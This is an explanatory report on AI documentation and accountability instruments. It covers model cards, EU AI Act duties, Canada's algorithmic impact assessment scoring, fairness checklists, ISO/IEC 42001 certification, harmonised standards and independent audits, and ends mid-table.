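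The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined 74,970 models hosted as of October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 32,111 of these (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords that marked each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
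|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they built the model and left out where it fails. These rates are also generous, because a section counts as filled in if it contains any text. Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed the data and 27.2% discussed the model. Liang and colleagues cite as typical a warning that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is no more useful than the vague credit entry. Tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically produced about 85% of the environmental sections.

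Other counts differ because researchers look for different things. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 0.3% of Hugging Face cards included ethical considerations, and the same share included caveats and recommendations. It compared the cards with the sections Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed, which is probably a stricter test than a keyword search.

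More recent samples look better in some respects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20% mentioned interpretability. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 1,000 popular models. Of these, 993 had a card, but only 231 of the 926 English cards contained at least 1,000 words of description. These samples are too different from Liang and colleagues' to establish a trend, but they suggest that popular models now nearly always have a card, and that the parts about misuse and failure are still the most neglected.

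### Whether a card attracts users

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

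In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is weak, since the batches went up only a week apart and the holiday fell within the three weeks after each. With so few models, a surge of interest in two or three could account for much of the 29% rise. The experiment is only tentative evidence that cards attract users.

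Downloads measure what users do. The experiment cannot show whether writing a card makes developers more careful, because the models' developers did not write these cards and the models stayed the same. A download also does not show that the user read the limitations. A card that deterred people for whom the model was unsuitable would have been useful, but it would have reduced the number of downloads.

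### Cards written by language models

Filling in a card is tedious, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) found that language models did poorly at answering standard questions about AI models. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, Liu and Jin (2024) built a system that retrieves relevant passages from a model's files and papers before writing the card, and reported that its cards were more complete than those written by people.

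Toma and colleagues used a language model to write model cards for 48 models from their papers and technical files. Of these cards, 26 (54%) were entirely accurate. The rest typically had one inaccurate section, often because it contained speculation or cited a source that did not support the statement. Accuracy depended most on whether a research paper was available. The generated text matched the human version least well in sections that need judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. The sample was favourable, because they chose popular models that already had long cards.

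Newer language models may well make fewer mistakes, and *MetaGAI* (2026) offers a larger benchmark for measuring this. But a language model cannot supply an error rate that nobody has measured, such as the rate for people with short credit histories. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because the creators would no longer have to think about their answers. A sensible compromise is to generate the factual fields, such as architecture and file formats, automatically and have the developers write the sections on use and failure.

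### What EU law requires

The European Union now legally requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content as duties for all these providers. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents.

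Providers must keep the technical documentation up to date and include training, testing and evaluation results, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the required items, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture and number of parameters. A voluntary code of practice provides a form for this documentation that, as The Decoder reported, also covers data sources and energy consumption. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to INNOQ's *Article 53*.

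Most of this information does not reach the public. The provider gives the full documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and gives developers who build on the model the information they need. A company can therefore leave its parameter count out of a public system card but must still give it to the AI Office if asked.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

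The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank may have to negotiate with the maker of a specialised credit model for the details it needs.

### Reflection, information and truth

Supporters of documentation expect it to make developers reflect and to inform users. The first effect is plausible because a question asked early can change what a team collects or tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine cards might have helped the makers of the toxicity detector find its bias sooner, but they did not test this. Boyd's later experiment with datasheets provides more direct evidence. The benefit to users is easier to see, as the credit example shows, if the entries are specific and someone reads them.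 *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

One objection to these documents is that nobody checks whether they are true, and their inventors largely concede this. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's contents, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity. Honest authors also make mistakes. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after the date on the card, removing a quotation that had come from a different model and correcting its account of an outside group's findings.

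Most models on Hugging Face get no outside scrutiny, though the best-known ones get some. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Anthropic's judgement, in its latest system card, that the model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. He relied partly on METR's separate estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times. He also complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have crossed its threshold for biological risk. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they disclose, and the AI Office can now compare a provider's documents with the model.

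Buyers can do some of the checking themselves if the entries are precise enough. A bank with records of 500 reliable borrowers with short credit histories could run the model on them and expect it to refuse about 150. If it refused 250, the bank would have reason to question the card or to conclude that its customers differ from those in the test. A vague entry could never fail such a check, which gives vendors a reason to prefer vagueness. Gebru and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure can also create legal risk. Buyers may therefore have to make precise entries a condition of purchase.

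## Checklists, self-assessments and impact assessments

Structured questionnaires cover matters that testing a model cannot settle, such as whether a government department has legal authority to automate a decision, or whether anyone consulted the people affected. The questions are the same for every project, and the answers are kept. An assessor considers the facts, chooses an answer and often writes down a reason. In some questionnaires, each answer also carries points, and the total determines which duties apply.

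### A fairness checklist written with practitioners

Checklists in other fields have failed when the people who had to use them did not help write them. Airline pilots, for example, skipped items they thought other checks already covered, and so missed critical actions. Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020).

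The researchers interviewed 14 people about how their teams handled fairness, while drafting a checklist from existing checklists and research. In the first round of workshops, 19 participants attached notes suggesting changes and used coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or difficult. The researchers then revised the draft and drew storyboards of teams using the checklist well and badly. In the second round, 21 participants commented on the revised draft and the storyboards.

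Most fairness work depended on individuals who raised concerns on their own initiative and worried that doing so would harm their careers. Participants hoped that a formal step would let them speak up without being labelled troublemakers. They also feared that teams would tick boxes without thinking, and one warned that any numerical target would be easy to game.

Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist* has no score or pass mark. Its six stages run from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and each is tied to meetings teams already hold, such as design reviews. At the first stage, a team considers who might be harmed and whether any group would prefer that the system not exist. If the team cannot remove a potential harm, it records why and considers abandoning the project. Later, it sets its own fairness criteria and decides how far the system may depart from them.

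A team can therefore complete every item using lenient criteria. The study also recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. It is good evidence of what such practitioners want from a checklist, but it did not test whether the checklist makes systems fairer.

### The EU expert group's self-assessment

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) covers more than fairness. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published it in 2020 for organisations to use voluntarily. Its questions follow the group's seven requirements:

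- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system and intervene in its operation.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality.
- Transparency: the organisation can trace and explain decisions, and tells people that they are dealing with AI.
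- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers effects on work, democracy and the environment.
- Accountability: others can audit the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

Most of the questions call for a yes or a no, such as whether the organisation has a strategy or procedures for avoiding unfair bias. A company with a two-page policy that nobody reads could give the same answer as one that measures error rates for each group before every release.

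In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) criticise the list for relying on yes-or-no answers, giving developers little practical advice, and lacking quantitative measures for principles such as fairness and explainability. They propose using an assurance case instead, a structured argument in which an organisation supports each claim with evidence that experts then check. This would distinguish companies that have measurements from those that only have a policy, but it would take far more work.

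### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada requires federal departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, if they use software to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this requirement may extend to AI agents. Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final version.

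The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add the points for the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
2. Add the points for the mitigation questions. If they reach 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, subtract 15% from the raw score. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
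3. Divide the result by 169 and find the level for that percentage.

The level determines many of the department's duties. The table lists the main ones, based on the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since renumbered the directive, and some details may also have changed.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
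|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As for Level III |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
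| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties apply at every level, including bias testing, monitoring and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

### A benefits system near a boundary

Suppose a department plans software that decides whether applicants qualify for a housing benefit, and its officials give the following answers. The scores are invented, but the maximums are current.

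| Risk area | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 34 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 95 |

The officials also claim 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, which earns the deduction. The score falls from 95 to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II.

Suppose the officials reported a documented process for testing data for bias and an up-to-date log of model changes, but the department has neither. If each of these two mitigation answers is worth 2 points, correcting both lowers the mitigation score to 58, or 75%. The department then loses the whole deduction, so the score returns to 95, or 56%, and the system moves to Level III. Either error alone would have had the same effect.

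Two answers about record-keeping and testing procedures determine whether a person has to decide each application. At Level II, the software could refuse an applicant without any official looking at the case. At Level III, an official has to make the final decision, and the head of the department has to approve the launch.

Most projects are not so close to a boundary. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, the deduction changes the level only for raw scores of 44 to 50, 86 to 100, and 128 to 150. But within those ranges, a department that is one point short on mitigation faces much heavier duties than one that just qualifies for the deduction.

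### What a published assessment looks like

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps process unemployment benefits. New information about a claim can require officers to recalculate the benefit, which happens about 300,000 times a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close claims in the "no change" group, subject to random checks, and assign officers to the rest.

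Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system scored 30 raw points and was rated Level I. No single answer earned more than 4 points. Changing two answers to add 4 points each would raise the total to 38, or 22% of the current maximum, so the system would still be at Level I.

The answers are less reassuring than that margin. Officials rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". In the same answer, they described the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as "no change" when the person is owed more money. They added that the model identifies unchanged claims accurately "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are, in which case one in ten should have led to a different benefit. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, in which case the figure does not measure how many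 people would lose money.

Six answers repeat the same paragraph about reducing the work backlog. Officials used it to justify their ratings for rights and freedoms and for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, although it addresses neither. Most of the points also came from technical matters, with 18 of the 30 from questions about data and 4 from a connection to other computer systems. The ratings for rights, equality, health and economic interests contributed 4 points combined. Data is still the most heavily weighted area in the current version, slightly ahead of impact.

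The government has since improved the wording. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials rate what the impacts "may be" rather than "will likely be", which makes it harder to dismiss an unlikely but serious harm. They must also name the human rights frameworks they considered. A new question covers the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the worst case in the unemployment example.

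### Who checks the answers

At Level II and above, outside experts review the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to begin by checking the answers against the available evidence to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. A careful reviewer would probably have caught the two wrong answers in the housing example.

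Level I systems need no such review, so a department that underestimates a system's risks enough for it to be rated Level I also avoids the experts most likely to notice the mistake. Privacy officials and lawyers still have a role, and the Secretariat oversees compliance, but only the reviewers have the specific task of confirming the level.

Under the tool's instructions, officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but it makes underestimating risk more likely for risk questions, because it scores an unknown risk as low.

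Even honest and well-informed assessors might disagree. Researchers could test this directly by giving several teams the same project file, then measuring how often their answers match beyond chance and how often they reach the same level. Few such measurements have been published. Until there are more, a level is best read as the department's own judgement in numerical form, and a project that scores close to a boundary is worth having a second team assess.

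Language models could draft the written answers, but there is also little evidence on how well they do so. The closest comparison is Toma and colleagues' study of generated model cards. Those cards matched human versions least well in the sections that need judgement, and impact assessments consist largely of such judgements. Canada's guide requires reviewers to disclose any use of generative AI, so readers can at least know whether a person or a program produced the analysis.

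### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its developer. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to score individuals' credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure are exempt.

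A bank that buys a credit-scoring model would thus have to carry out its own assessment, though it may rely on earlier work by the model's maker. It must describe:

- how it will use the system in its own processes;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- which specific harms they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the bank will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

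The bank then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Article 27 is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, so the assessment should become compulsory then.

Some governments already have similar instruments, such as the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment. After a pilot, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) received recommendations to explore aligning it with Article 27 and to coordinate assessments between municipalities that use the same algorithm. Coordination would save work, but each municipality would still have to consider its own residents and how its staff use the results.

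The instruments differ in how much they leave to the assessor.

| | Fixed in advance | Left to the assessor | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness checklist | Topics and stages | Fairness criteria, acceptable limits, and whether to continue | None unless the organisation adds one |
| ALTAI | Seven requirements and their questions | What is enough to justify a yes | None unless the organisation adds one |
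| Canada's assessment | Questions, points and thresholds | The facts and ratings behind each answer | Duties that depend on the level |
| EU assessment | Required contents | Method, seriousness of each harm, and adequacy of the safeguards | Report to the authority |

Canada's method makes projects easier to compare and prevents a department from choosing its own threshold. But because a lower score means less work, officials have a reason to choose favourable answers. Teams using the fairness checklist have less reason to do this because their answers have no consequences, which also means a team under pressure to launch can ignore the checklist.

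### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors construct "impacts" in order to evaluate a system, and that organisations may construct them from whatever they can conveniently measure. These impacts can be far removed from the harm that people experience, even when the answers in an assessment are accurate.

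The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition company that allows accuracy to differ by no more than 10% between groups such as young Black women and older white men. The company could meet this limit without mentioning the distress or lost income of people its system repeatedly fails to recognise. If it chooses both the measure and the limit, it can produce a favourable assessment without stating anything false.

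Companies have the data and know how their systems work, which is a practical reason to let them carry out assessments but not to let them decide alone which harms matter. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) offers ten components for judging an assessment process, the last of which is harms and redress. By that standard, a process that measures impacts but gives injured people no remedy is incomplete.

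One proposed safeguard is to publish the assessments, which lets outsiders notice problems such as the repeated paragraph in the unemployment assessment, but only if they can find and understand the document. During a review of Canada's directive, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for better assessments that were easier to find, and for a public register of automated systems. The Secretariat also listed the scoring method as an issue for later reviews. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the federal AI register that now exists, cautions that how well impact assessments work depends on how institutions carry them out and what incentives those institutions have.

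Another proposal is to involve the people affected, preferably before the organisation has settled the design. This takes money and time, and most of the practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues expected difficulty in getting outside views, often for lack of resources. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, which became front-page news during the assessment. They ask, among other things, who pays for such work and how organisations respond to the evidence it produces.

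Canada's scoring gives departments only a weak incentive to consult. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67, more than the 62 it needs for the deduction.

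## Management standards, certification and audits

An impact assessment covers one project, and the department that completes it is mostly judging its own work. A management standard covers how an organisation handles all its AI projects, and an outside auditor can check whether the organisation follows it. Auditors can also examine the AI system itself, sometimes without its owner's consent.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

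NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. The right-hand column applies them to the invented credit-scoring model from earlier, which wrongly refused 30% of reliable borrowers with short credit histories and 11% of those with longer ones.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training for all its AI work | Names a manager who can stop a release |
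| Map | Describes a system's purpose, setting and possible harms | Notes that recent immigrants often have short credit histories |
| Measure | Chooses tests and tracks the results | Compares wrongful refusals by length of history |
| Manage | Ranks the risks and decides how to respond | Restricts the model, changes it or accepts the gap |

The 2023 version breaks these functions down into 72 desired outcomes. One is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but NIST leaves it to the organisation to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Two lenders could both follow the framework while one tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points and the other a gap of 20. Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that both NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act lack the detailed procedures needed to apply them consistently. NIST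 also issues no certificates, so a buyer has only the vendor's word that it follows the framework.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier inspects

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation directs its AI work. Because it consists of requirements, an outside firm can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct its failures. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others in a statement of applicability.

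Certification usually proceeds as follows:

1. The certifier reads the main documents, including the policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the organisation is ready.
2. Its auditors interview staff and follow a sample of AI systems through the records. For the credit model, they might ask for the data records, the test report, the approval to release and the log of complaints.
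3. They report any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The organisation has to correct the serious ones before it can get a certificate.
4. The certifier issues a certificate, normally for three years, and returns at least once a year to check a further sample.

Sampling limits what the auditors can find. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems and never tested four of them for bias, although its own rules require it. If the auditors pick five systems at random, the chance that they miss all four is

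(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 57%

If auditors pick ten systems, the chance is still 30%. They can improve these odds by choosing the riskiest systems first, provided the company's list of systems is complete.

The certificate names the organisation, the sites and activities it covers, the standard, the certifier and the dates. It might state that the AI management system for developing credit-scoring software at a Dublin office conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. A buyer should read the scope closely, because the same company's fraud-detection software may fall outside it.

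A certificate of this kind covers a company's procedures, not the measured properties of its models. Suppose the credit company's rules require it to compare error rates by length of credit history and to have a director approve any gap above 10 points. The auditors find a test report showing a gap of 19 points and a signed approval with reasons. The company passes because it followed its procedure, even though the model still wrongly refuses 30% of reliable borrowers with short histories. A competitor with a much fairer model could fail because its records are poor.

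Certifying a model's fairness or robustness would require a standard for the test itself. Khullar distinguishes standards for organisational processes from standards for technical measurement. Agarwal and Nene list some technical measurement standards, including ISO/IEC TS 4213 for the performance of classifiers, ISO/IEC 24029-2 for the robustness of neural networks, and an Indian telecommunications standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, which includes a certification process. A certificate based on one of these could report a result for a particular version of a model, but that result would have the same weaknesses as the metric used.

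### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. For most stand-alone uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider does this itself:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act.
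2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A CE mark on a credit model is therefore the provider's own statement that the model conforms, although national authorities can investigate the model later and impose penalties.

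Some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need approval from a notified body (an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products) unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, which often also involves a notified body.

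Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this assessment covers the system itself. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure, so what counts as appropriate depends largely on the technical standards.

### Harmonised standards and the new dates

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a particular law. Using one is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. The presumption begins when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews each finished AI standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law.

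ISO/IEC 42001 does not qualify. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office judged in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. BSI (2026), a British company that sells standards and certification, compared the standard with Article 17 in a webinar for providers. BSI found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and noted that companies can choose among its controls for data management. A certified company would have to fill these gaps before it could rely on its existing system.

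The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for providers' quality management systems. According to the law firm CMS, the 2025 draft turned Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. The dates in the table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026; Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation; and the amending law.

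| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April and August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original and extended deadlines |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU adopts the law that postpones the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286, which starts the presumption |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
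| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also lists delays in setting up national bodies and procedures for conformity assessment.

EN 18286 covers only the quality management system, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything" is an exaggeration. In October 2026 it was the only harmonised standard available under the Act, and the others were still in development. A credit-scoring company could use EN 18286 to show that it has proper procedures, but would have to find its own way to show that its model is accurate and robust enough.

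Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, and refers providers of these models to the voluntary code of practice. European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity.

The drafting process has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Because the Act leaves so much undefined, whoever writes the standard for accuracy or bias will in practice decide what most providers have to do, and outsiders can challenge those choices only if they can see them being made.

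### Trust marks

Papademas and colleagues found that the 24 trust and quality marks in the OECD catalogue mostly apply at the validation and monitoring stages. By then, poor data or a badly chosen purpose may be expensive to correct.

The marks were aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and many were also meant for all employees of an organisation. Few were meant for policymakers, regulators or the wider public sector. The required skills included programming, data management and general IT. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks to regulate themselves.

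That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The catalogue's "target users" may be the people who have to meet the criteria, and a mark that developers must earn can still inform customers. Whether a mark is self-policing depends on who checks the criteria, who pays for the check and whether the issuer ever withdraws the mark. A buyer should ask these questions before giving a mark any weight.

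### Who pays for an audit and who can publish it

The same questions apply to audits. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal audits from external ones by journalists, researchers, regulators and others. Auditors hired by the company are worth treating as a third group.

| | Internal | Contracted | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Staff outside the product team | A firm that the company hires | Journalists, academics, campaigners or regulators |
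| Access | Usually the widest, including code and data | Whatever the contract allows | Public outputs, donated data, or records obtained under legal powers |
| Payment | Salary from the company | Fee from the company | Grants, news organisations or public funds |
| Publication | The company decides | Depends on the contract | The auditor decides, at some legal risk |

Some arrangements fall between these types. For instance, METR took no payment for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could edit its draft summary.

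Auditors with wide access are often less independent. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies tend to let in people who are willing to say nice things about the technology. Companies that offer outsiders a data connection often ask them to explain in advance what they plan to study, which gives the company time to prepare. Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed a journalist who preferred to work from outside, because a system's outputs are what affect people. Auditing from outside works well for showing that a system treats groups differently, but it seldom reveals why.

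Independent auditors also risk retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform with data donated by volunteers. Facebook suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped the claim after the Commission called it inaccurate. Several auditors feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for collecting data in ways a website's terms forbid. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, but a company can still sue or block an auditor.

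The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from outside AI. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment. AI auditors also rarely have a legal limit as clear as the one for smoke. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to doubt an audit when the audited organization chose the auditor and nobody rechecked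 the results.

### What audit tools exist

Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 audit tools up to September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They sorted the tools into seven audit stages. The counts per stage add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage.

| Stage | Tools | Typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standards identification and management | 184 | State principles, or supply checklists and documentation templates |
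| Performance analysis | 116 | Measure accuracy or fairness, or explain outputs |
| Harms discovery | 43 | Record incidents, or find systems that need an audit |
| Data collection | 42 | Gather outputs from websites, simulated users or volunteers |
| Advocacy | 13 | Help people organise or find legal precedents |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Give auditors controlled access to a model or its data |
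| Audit communication | 2 | Present data to a wider audience |

An auditor who already has a model and its data can choose from many evaluation tools, including 63 for accuracy and safety, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness. Only two are for qualitative analysis. Auditors doubted some of the methods and could not always inspect them, because 30% of performance tools were proprietary.

The total of 184 standards tools is misleading because 75 were statements of principle and 41 were checklists or similar self-assessments. Interviewees still could not tell which metrics would satisfy a given law, and some wanted guidance on matters other than fairness. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors of the same product could therefore test different things and reach verdicts that are not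 comparable.

Access to data is scarcer. Companies built three-quarters of the 12 transparency tools, and only a quarter were open source. Outsiders have responded by building their own data-collection tools, nearly three-quarters of which are open source, but some of these break whenever a website changes. Even when auditors had the data, they spent much of their time working out what it meant, and the survey found no tools made for that task.

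The shortage of audit tools is worst after the evaluation, when somebody has to act on the findings. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports, so auditors cannot easily learn what others have found, and journalists cannot check whether a company fixed a problem. Software could provide a registry, but not a penalty for ignoring it. One auditor from a civil society group argued that designing an audit's consequences should matter as much as designing the audit.

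The survey covers mainly English-language tools from Western organisations, and it predates many current tools for language models and agents. The number of tools is also an imperfect guide to what auditors need, since one law guaranteeing access could help them more than dozens of programs for collecting data from websites.

### Assurance programmes

Governments have begun to support a market in AI assurance, meaning services that check AI systems and report on them to others. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers, then opened a continuing programme. The pilot tested complete applications, such as a tool that summarises medical records, in their intended settings. Its report advised testers to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output, and to be careful when using a language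 model as a judge. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether testing reduced harm.

The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 UK firms sold AI assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap, it identified the quality of those services, a shortage of skills and limited access to information as obstacles, and proposed to start with a code of ethics and a professional certification scheme for assessors. Certification could raise the standard of assessors' work, but they would still depend on their client companies for access and fees.

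## How code-based and procedural instruments differ and combine

An assessor can measure a model's error rate by running software, but has to question people to find out who is responsible for the errors. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* that guidelines and self-assessments cover both the social and technical sides of a system but often lack precise measurements, while toolkits measure well but cover only narrow parts of trustworthiness.

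| | Code-based | Procedural |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | A model, its data or its outputs | An organisation's purposes, decisions and records |
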